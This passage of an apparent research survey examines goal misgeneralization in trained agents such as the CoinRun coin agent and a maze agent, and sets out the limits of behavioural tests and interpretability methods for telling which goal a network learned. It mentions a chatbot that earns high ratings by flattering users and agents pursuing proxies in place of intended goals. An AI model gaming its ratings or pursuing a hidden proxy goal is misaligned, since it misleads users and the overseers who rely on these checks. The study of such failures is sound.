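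### A goal as a mechanism

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for goals in how a system adapts. They add a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which represents how the variable depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse on ice moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone changes that probability to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for getting cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's decision.

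The mouse would also adapt to a change in the ice. To find out what the mouse values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues disconnect each variable from its effects and check whether the mouse still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer influences whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so position is only a means. Getting cheese has no effects to disconnect, and the mouse still adapts to changes in it, so getting cheese is the utility.

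The coin agent's trained network no longer learns, so it can't adapt to a new rule. Kenton and colleagues say that such a frozen policy is generally not an agent by their definition, though the training process that produced it is. If the designers had rewarded standing still, training would have produced a network that stood still. The training process therefore has the reward as its utility, as the designers intended. Under this definition, goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between that process and a network that runs past coins but has no goal.

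Two assumptions behind their method are also doubtful here. The first is that an agent behaves optimally after every change to a mechanism that it can learn about. But in the corner mazes described earlier, standard training still produced a corner-seeking mouse after the researchers changed the rule for placing cheese in 1 percent of levels. The second is that when several decision rules are equally good, the agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. In the original coin levels, running to the end and going for the coin are equally good, so the order alone would determine which the agent learned. The method takes that order as given and leaves it out of the graph.

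The definition can also divide one learner into several agents. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different utilities in a simple actor-critic learner, since the actor tries to follow the critic's advice and the critic tries to predict the reward. They also accept a coarser graph with the pair as a single agent. The coin agent doesn't quite fit the finer graph, because its actor kept running through the wall that its critic valued most.

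### A goal as an intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a thought experiment: an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he could have had the money without the fire, he wouldn't have lit it, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

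For the coin agent, the alternative action could be standing still at the start of the level. If standing still were guaranteed to bring the agent into contact with the coin, it might be just as good as running, depending on what the agent values and how it represents the game. Ward and colleagues illustrate why representation matters with the example of Louis, who accidentally runs over a pedestrian on his way to kill his uncle. The pedestrian is his uncle, but Louis doesn't know this, so he doesn't intend the death.

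In the coin levels, the end of the level and the coin are in nearly the same place, much as the uncle and the pedestrian are the same man. If the agent's model of the game were "reach the end → touch the coin → reward", it would intend both steps, because the definition also covers necessary means. If its model were "reach the end → reward", touching the coin would be a side effect. Whether the network contains any such model is a question about its internals.

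Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition of intention, based on how an agent adapts to interventions. They show that it agrees with the first definition if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts only to gain utility. The coin agent isn't robustly optimal with respect to the coin. The two definitions could still agree for some other utility, but assuming one would already assume what the agent is after.

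The definition is more useful for the agent that collected too many keys. A researcher could open every chest at the start of an episode and check whether the agent still went after keys. If it did, it could not be collecting them in order to open chests.

### Goals in someone's picture of the world

Every candidate so far has been something the program records. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that most human goals instead concern things people infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In statistical terms, these are latent variables in a person's own model of the world. Yet people want the things themselves to go well, not just to believe that they do.

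The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, if any, correspond to those in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person's model contains a variable for it, but nothing in the world corresponds to that variable. An AI system that adopted the person's model would make bad predictions, but a better model would contain no ghosts whose happiness the system could promote. Trees are an easier case, because they form a real pattern that an observer with a very different model could also discover.

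More data about people's choices wouldn't necessarily solve this. Someone may value the happiness of strangers whom none of their actions will ever affect, so nothing they do can reveal that value. Asking people to rank possible worlds from pictures can also mislead the system, because they will rank a world lower if they see mass graves in the news, and the system may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

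In the coin game, the designers' idea of a coin is unusually easy to match to an entry in the program's memory, because programmers wrote the program with that idea in mind.

A company training a chatbot can't record helpfulness directly, so it has to train on something it can record, such as ratings, conversation length or whether a user returns. Rice calls this kind of constraint the "tyranny of availability": scientists choose variables from among those they can measure and model. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a later summary of the essay, adds that some of what people value, such as another person's inner experience of happiness, cannot be recorded at all.

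Ratings also have the cholesterol problem. An answer's rating could go up because the chatbot corrected an error or because it flattered the user. These changes could produce the same rating but have opposite effects on how much the answer helped, so we can't say much about how do(rating = high) affects helpfulness until we know how the rating rose.

### When a stand-in is enough

A defender of the confounding account can reply that a stand-in for the one true goal variable is enough, provided that every intervention of interest affects all the candidate variables in the same way. The second cholesterol example supports this reply. Total cholesterol is a good variable for predicting heart disease there because its parts no longer matter separately.

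The original coin test meets the condition. The researchers moved the coin without changing its appearance, its reward or whether it ended the level. An agent that missed the coin therefore failed on all five readings, whichever one the designers intended. The failure rate would have been the same if the researchers had counted contacts, rewards or early endings.

An invisible coin doesn't meet the condition, because it separates the pixels from the other four. An agent that runs past an invisible coin has missed the object without ignoring a picture of a coin. The yellow line experiment also fails the condition, because its test separated one object's colour from its shape, and the designers had never chosen between the two.

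The proxy also needs a variable to stand in for it. "The end of the level" could be the wall, the right-hand edge or the direction right, and these also coincide in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues mention that a tall, left-facing wall could explain the agent's behaviour, and say that showing some plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between these versions of the proxy. A test with a wall that the agent could pass through showed that the agent was following a direction.

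The reply therefore works best when someone can list the interventions in advance. In CoinRun the list is short, and a programmer can check each item. For a chatbot, the list would have to include every kind of request and every change in its users that could make ratings and helpfulness diverge. If the chatbot keeps earning high ratings with unhelpful answers, it is still doing well on the reward that trained it. By the distinction drawn at the start, this is a misspecified reward, not goal misgeneralization, although a graph with "rating" in place of the goal would show neither failure.

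## Can behaviour show which feature an agent uses?

Researchers can test what an agent responds to without looking inside its network. They change one feature of the input, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the agent acts differently. If x and x′ are two values of the feature and r is the rest of the input, the agent relies on the feature in situation r when, for some action a,

π(a | x, r) ≠ π(a | x′, r)

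Behavioural reliance in this sense can vary between situations. For example, the T-maze agent still relied on the signal at its starting cell after it had stopped doing so near the exits.

### When changing one feature misleads

The test is hard to interpret when two features always occur together in training. The table shows when three invented policies make the agent jump.

| Wall in view | Coin in view | In training? | Policy using the wall | Policy using the coin | Policy using either |
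|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps |
| No | Yes | No | Stands | Jumps | Jumps |
| Yes | No | No | Jumps | Stands | Jumps |
| No | No | Yes | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Suppose a tester starts from the first row and removes one feature at a time. Removing the wall stops the first policy from jumping, and removing the coin stops the second. Neither change affects the third policy, so the tester would wrongly conclude that it uses neither feature. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same problem for neurons in a network, where redundancy is very common. It states that only testing every combination is guaranteed to find all the causes. For 20 features that are each present or absent, that would take about a million tests.

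The two middle rows never occur in training, so the agent's behaviour there is an extrapolation. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines a common way of measuring a feature's importance, which is to shuffle its values between examples and record how much worse the model's predictions become. If two features are strongly correlated, shuffling one creates many combinations far from the training data. The score then partly reflects how the model handles those unfamiliar combinations, and it exaggerates the importance of correlated features.

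*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricting the shuffles to keep the altered examples close to the original distribution. In the coin levels, that would rule out every informative test, because the coin was always beside the wall. Extrapolation is also less of a problem here, since we want to know what the agent does in unfamiliar levels. But a test on one kind of unfamiliar level may not predict behaviour on another, or show which feature the agent used in training.

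Some features are hard to vary separately. Image researchers have long tested classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture has an advantage in these pictures because it also fills the background, and that it carries colour and pieces of outline with it. They also distinguish the feature a network follows when two conflict from the feature it needs for ordinary pictures. In their own tests, which weakened one feature at a time, the standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy on pictures with smoothed textures but only 28 percent on pictures with shuffled pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

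Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling may destroy more of the information that separates categories. They estimated this damage with a fixed set of image measurements, then compared blurring with warping at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely on texture. However, they tested warping instead of shuffling, and a different damage measure might match blurring and warping differently, although three alternative measures gave broadly similar trends.

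### The coin agent's actor and critic

At least three descriptions fit the coin agent's behaviour in training: "move right", "go to the wall" and "go to the coin". The agent's behaviour when the coin was moved counts against the third, although it missed fewer coins than it would have if they had been invisible. That test doesn't distinguish between the first two descriptions, but Langosco and colleagues did so with experiments on the agent's critic (which predicts the return) and actor (which chooses the moves).

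A visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's predictions for 950 pictures. The pictures from before the end of the level help rule out a critic that raises its prediction when either the coin or the end wall is visible. The end wall is usually out of view in those pictures, so a visible coin should have raised such a critic's predictions.

When the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction in a typical episode peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. The actor still kept moving the agent right all 114 times the agent reached the wall.

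So the critic followed the wall and the actor followed a direction, even though both take input from the same image-processing layers. They can follow different proxies because the critic only helps to train the actor, which chooses its moves without the critic once training is over. Langosco and colleagues note that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

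A weakness of the result for the actor is that training levels ended when it touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to choose a move after arriving. Even an actor that had learned to go to the wall would have had no practice staying there. A level with the end wall to the agent's left would separate the two descriptions better, but it would look even less like the training levels.

### Agents and devices

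These experiments compare a few descriptions that the researchers thought of in advance. Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, using a test of whether any goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule does. The definition builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes a system as a device by specifying its output for each input, and as an agent by specifying what it tries to maximize. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent trying to win, because describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers. Either description suits a thermostat about equally well.

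Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The definition compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

The weights η are priors for how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy's goal misgeneralizes if the policy gets low reward in the test and, on average, p_agt is greater than p_dev for its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then gives each goal R a weight proportional to p(τ | R) × η(R), and the goals with the highest weights best explain the behaviour.

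Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20-by-20 grid. They gave equal weight to each possible goal, which was either to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the actual goal wherever it was. The devices chose each move based on their last move and the kind of square directly ahead. Both agents and devices could make mistakes at an unknown rate. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means a better explanation.

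| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Starts somewhere new and wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means the agent explanation makes the trajectory about 8 million times more likely. The wanderer in the third row moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed a route it had memorized. Any particular sequence of 50 random choices among four directions has a probability of (1/4)^50, whose negative logarithm is 69.3, so no goal explains the wandering better than chance. The method separates skilled from unskilled behaviour, but it classifies both the second and fourth rows as agents. Only the low reward marks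 the second as a misgeneralization. The researchers wrote programs to produce all four kinds of trajectory, so the table tests the definition but doesn't show how well the definition would classify trained networks.

The results depend on the prior over goals. If the list contained only the actual goal, it would not explain why the agent in the second row walked to an empty square. In CoinRun, the list would need to include moving right. A prior that is too permissive can cause the opposite error. Orseau and colleagues warn that, with one choice of priors, everything may look like an agent, because the prior penalizes a device description for every rule but does not penalize an agent description for planning. They suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes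 intractable in large environments.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a related objection. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and adding one more condition to a goal always produces another candidate. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property, and that a goal-directedness score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer. The objection weakens the claim that an agent has one true goal more than it weakens the claim that "move right" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "go to the coin".

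The other half of the definition, low reward, is also incomplete. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. In the invented figures used earlier, the coin agent's reward was low relative to what was possible, since it earned 5.9 per level in the test and an agent that headed for the coin earned 9.5. In their own work on catastrophes, Marklund and colleagues instead compare an agent's reward with the value people would get if nobody deployed it. That value is zero in CoinRun, so the coin agent would still count as beneficial, while the agent that followed a misleading partner would count as harmful because it scored below zero.

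### Offering detours

An agent may pursue several things at once. One proposal from online discussion of the coin experiment was to put several proxies in the same level so that going to one takes the agent away from the others. If the agent makes a detour to the coin when the coin is close, and to the wall when the wall is close, it must care at least somewhat about both, because it gives up progress towards one to reach the other. If it never makes a detour for a proxy, however near, then under this proposal the agent doesn't value that proxy. Requiring a detour makes the test informative, because an agent running through a level will touch some coins by accident. The tests that produced preference scores for coloured shapes also made agents choose between objects, but didn't vary the distances systematically.

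Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through a grid towards a goal square, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. It picked up this key in 17 percent of episodes. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 percent went towards the key, whereas random mistakes would probably go that way about half the time. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of episodes.

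The second grid shows only how the model chooses between equally short paths, because taking the key added no moves. The wasted moves in the first grid are closer to a detour, but 97.2 percent of the model's moves there were optimal. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that keys mattered. Arghal and colleagues add that in any such test, an agent may fail to reach something through lack of ability rather than lack of interest.

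### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to try to infer the reward function it maximizes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out how much an observer can learn about this function by choosing the agent's environments. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x, and some of the shortest paths pass through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little, but its behaviour in this maze is the same either way.

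The observer can find out by moving the walls. In a new maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20 percent, y's value must be at least 0.8^7, or about 21 percent, of x's. A detour test can measure how much an agent values something if the observer knows how the agent discounts delay.

Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, because more experiments can remove it. They contrast it with representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove. For instance, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes what an agent does. They regard this second kind as mostly harmless, since it only concerns the units of reward.

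If the observer can design any environment, a few experiments are enough. In each experiment, the agent chooses between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best one. With 400 states, this takes about nine experiments. The observer finds the worst state in the same way, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

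Real observers have less freedom to change the environment. In simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the observer could only move walls, the best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square, when the highest reward was 10. The error fell when the observer chose more mazes and watched the agent in those too.

Langosco and colleagues connect their own experiments to experimental unidentifiability, which can lead to goal misgeneralization when the situations that separate the agent's goal from the intended one appear only in the test. During training, this ambiguity leaves open which goal the network will learn. Afterwards, an observer who sees only the training levels can't tell which goal it learned. Moving the coin in a test helps the observer tell the goals apart, but by then the network has already learned its goal.

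Amin and Singh's guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. The coin agent doesn't, because it sometimes dies or gets stuck. An observer who assumed it was optimal would have to conclude that it preferred to die each time it did. Arghal and colleagues consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

### Predicting behaviour in an unseen environment

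Often nobody can run the informative experiment before deployment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can still infer. They make three main assumptions:

1. The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever maximizes its expected utility under that model.
2. The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.
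3. The observer knows the agent's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, and has data on the results of every decision in training.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common types, and neither the observer nor the AI can tell which type a patient is. In the table, "raised" is one of two possible levels of blood pressure.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Healthy after treatment 0? | Healthy after treatment 1? |
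|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised | No | Yes |
| 2 | Not raised | No | Yes |
| 3 | Not raised | Yes | No |
| 4 | Raised | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Not raised | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60 percent of patients in training and treatment 0 for 40 percent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that sets blood pressure to the raised level. The training data show how the treatments work at that level only for patients of types 1 and 4. The other 60 percent could all respond well or all respond badly.

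Treatment 1 will therefore work for between 40 and 100 percent of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 percent. The AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 is between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent, while in the other the figures are 40 and 80 percent. An observer can't tell which model describes the AI, and so can't rule out either treatment.

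For an intervention that sets a variable to z, and an agent that chooses without seeing any other information, the smallest possible advantage of decision d over decision d* is

P_d(z, success) − [P_d*(z, success) + 1 − P_d*(z)]

The subscripts show which decision each training probability refers to. The observer can rule out d* if the result is above zero for some d. In the medical example, the result is 0.4 − (0.2 + 1 − 0.4) = −0.4. If treatments 1 and 0 kept their success rates of 100 and 50 percent among patients with raised blood pressure, the observer could predict treatment 1 once more than two-thirds of the training patients had raised blood pressure. Data from several environments can also narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, they can't rule out any decision from the training data.

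The third assumption is a serious obstacle for goal misgeneralization, where the agent's utility is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider an AI that has learned its own measure of health, which agrees with the intended measure in at least 90 percent of the cases where the intended one indicates health. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, and that of treatment 0 from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

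The bounds are just as weak for the coin agent. No training level had a coin in the middle, so every probability in the formula that involves z is zero. The smallest possible advantage of any decision is therefore 0 − (0 + 1 − 0) = −1, even if the observer knows the agent's goal exactly.

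## Can looking inside the network show which feature it uses?

Someone who only watches an agent has to guess what it would do in levels they cannot build. Researchers who have the trained network can also read every number it computes between the input image and the action, and change those numbers to see how the action changes. They call this mechanistic interpretability.

"The network uses the wall" could mean any of three things:

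1. Someone could work out from the network's internal numbers whether a wall is in view.
2. Changing the internal numbers that carry this information would change the output.
3. The calculation contains a step that stands for the wall, and not for something broader such as "wall or coin".

A feature can be decodable without affecting the output, and it can affect the output without having a step of its own.

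### One small network, four methods

Consider an invented network with two inputs. Let w be 1 if a wall is in view and 0 otherwise, and let c do the same for a coin. The network computes two hidden values and adds them to decide how strongly to favour moving right:

h₁ = w + c

h₂ = w − c

output = h₁ + h₂

| Wall (w) | Coin (c) | In training? | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
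| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The output is always 2w, so the coin makes no difference to it.

Probing means training a small separate model, the probe, to predict a feature from the hidden values. A probe trained on all four rows can recover the coin exactly, as (h₁ − h₂)/2, although the coin has no effect on the output. On the training rows alone, h₁/2 predicts the wall and the coin equally well, so a probe trained to predict the wall could be identical to one trained to predict the coin.

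Attribution divides the output among the inputs or the hidden values. A common method, integrated gradients, raises the inputs gradually from a baseline such as zero and adds up each one's contribution along the way. For the picture with both objects, it correctly credits the wall with 2 and the coin with 0. Among the hidden values, it credits h₁ with 2 and h₂ with 0. But h₁ responds to the coin as strongly as to the wall, so a researcher who saw coins in the pictures that activate h₁ might name it "the coin unit" and credit the coin by mistake.

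Activation patching copies a hidden value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the picture with both objects but copies in h₁ from the picture with only a wall. The output falls from 2 to 1, and since the two pictures differ only in the coin, the coin seems to matter. But copying both hidden values leaves the output at 2. Patching h₁ alone was misleading because it gave the network a combination, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, that none of the four pictures produces.

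Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the network's whole calculation. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, such as "check for a wall, then move right if there is one", and looks for a mapping between its variables and the hidden values. Here (h₁ + h₂)/2 can represent the wall. To test this, the researcher takes the picture with only a coin and swaps in the wall variable from the picture with only a wall. The algorithm's output changes from 0 to 2. In the network, the swap gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the output is also 2. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

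Neither hidden value stands for the wall by itself, so whether the network has a "wall" step depends on whether the mapping may combine them. If the researcher swaps hidden values only between training pictures, the algorithm "check for a coin" also passes every test, with h₁ standing for the coin. Looking inside the network doesn't help tell the two features apart if the researcher uses only the limited pictures from training.

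### Crediting the coin in CoinRun

A year before the coin experiment, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, inspected an agent trained on the original CoinRun. They used integrated gradients to trace the critic's predictions of success back to a middle layer of the network. The layer is made up of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that responds to some pattern in different parts of the picture. One group of channels responded to coins and was usually credited with raising the critic's prediction. In one frame, the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and the critic's estimate of success rose from 95 to 98 percent.

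Hilton and colleagues warned that the credit could be hard to interpret because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would make about the same predictions in ordinary levels, but if a coin appeared in the middle of a level, the first would add 1 point and the second 3.

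They also tested some features by editing the network. When they removed the feature for buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles, the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. Other failures barely changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20 percent, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

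Koch and colleagues later ran the same agent on levels with the coin moved. It ignored the coin and ran to the end, so the credit the coin received in ordinary levels had not predicted the agent's behaviour. When they applied the attribution tools to these levels, the coin generally no longer received positive credit. Coins also appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

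An online critique pointed out problems with this second analysis. The agent had trained on the original game, but the altered levels came from the later Procgen version, so the coin's position was not the only change. Koch and colleagues had also used the altered levels to choose which features to display and to measure their credit, so a coin feature could have become too weak to be displayed while still having some influence. Even a real drop in credit could occur either because the feature responds less to a moved coin or because later layers give its response less weight.

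The critique suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their credit on altered ones. The later comparison of the critic's predictions with and without a coin used only the network's output, so it did not require choosing features.

### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini and colleagues changed the numbers inside the maze network that seemed to represent the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye whose activity followed the cheese's position.

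They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's moves mainly by carrying the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

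The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner.

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel to send the agent straight to a target square gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all squares. Editing all eleven channels raised this to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target raised it further, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

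This is good evidence that the cheese's location is decodable and affects the agent's moves, but it doesn't show that the eleven channels are the network's own unit for "cheese". Mini and colleagues also located circuits for only one of the agent's goals, reaching the cheese, so their inspection doesn't show how the network represents the corner, the goal it should not have learned.

### A language model's map of its grid

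Arghal and colleagues showed in behavioural tests that a useless key still attracted GPT-OSS-20B, and they also probed the model's internal activations. Their probes classified each square of the grid as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe classified 75.7 percent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry. For example, the probe usually found the goal but also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal.

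These maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one, so the model may have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map. But the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better overall, since about 87 percent of them were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one.

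The researchers then patched activations between grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Although the map was decodable from single layers, patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while patching all layers at once always did. However, patching every layer at the words that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model uses the information.

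The model's behaviour revealed that the key influenced it, but the probes had no category for keys, so they couldn't show why. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its earlier training, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. To test this inside the network, someone would have to look for the key specifically.

### Attribution can do no better than guessing

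Better experiments might remove the practical limits of these inspections. But several theoretical results suggest that the tests themselves may not single out one explanation, which would be a deeper problem.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

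Even with one feature, credit that satisfies completeness may not reflect how much small changes to the feature affect the output. Suppose a network's output depends only on the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.8, and the baseline is 0 (black). Completeness requires the pixel's credit to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. If the output rises from 0 to 1 by brightness 0.5 and then stays flat, the pixel gets a credit of 1, although small changes to its brightness have no effect. If the output instead rises from 0 to 1 and then falls steeply, passing through 0 at brightness 0.8, small changes to the pixel change the output a lot, but its credit is 0.

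Bilodeau and colleagues prove that networks flexible enough to make such shapes always allow this kind of confusion. Suppose someone uses the credits to decide whether a network is sensitive to a feature. Let the sensitivity of this test be its worst-case rate of correctly detecting a dependence, and its specificity the worst-case rate of correctly finding none. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

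The theorem shows that attribution does no better than a coin toss in the worst case over all networks in the class, but it leaves open whether attribution works on typical ones. In experiments on eight standard datasets, though, SHAP and integrated gradients also performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods could do better on tabular data but not on images.

One approach is to change the feature many times and record the output, which is a behavioural test. Another is to attribute the output to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to individual features can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups can succeed. For the coin agent, however, attribution to "wall and coin" as a group would not show which of the two the agent uses.

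### Many algorithms in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps differ between the two.

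The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms using causal abstraction and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

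Missing data can't explain this result, because there are only four combinations of inputs and the networks trained on all of them. By contrast, testing all four combinations of wall and coin settles which object affects the small network's output. Méloux and colleagues therefore cast more doubt on claims about a network's internal steps than on claims about which inputs matter.

### When the mapping does the work

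The small network has a "wall" step only if the mapping may combine h₁ and h₂. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the mapping may be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still produce every possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and choose hidden values that produce that answer.

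The experiments used the Pythia family of language models. The task was to read a sentence in which one person gives something to another and name the recipient. With a flexible mapping, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. With linear mappings, accuracy tracked the models' actual performance on the task more closely. The flexible mappings also failed when the test sentences contained new names, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones.

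Some claims about the coin agent can still be informative despite the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the algorithm and the network give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. For the small network and "check for a coin", this assumption fails when the input contains a coin but no wall.

### No standard list of features

Researchers can let an algorithm find the features instead of starting with variables such as "wall". A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions in a network's activations and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalizes approximation errors and the use of many directions at once.

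Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the result depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network represents objects with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, could describe a blue square using two entries. A larger dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, could describe it using only "blue square". The penalty favours the larger dictionary's description because it uses fewer entries.

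The same could happen with the agent trained to reach a yellow line. If a dictionary has a single entry for "yellow line", it can't show whether the agent follows colour or shape.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for the language model GPT-2 Small. Some entries in larger dictionaries captured information that the smaller ones missed. Other entries were combinations, such as one for "Einstein" that split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They are unsure whether a standard set of units exists.

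### Do the explanations differ in ways that matter?

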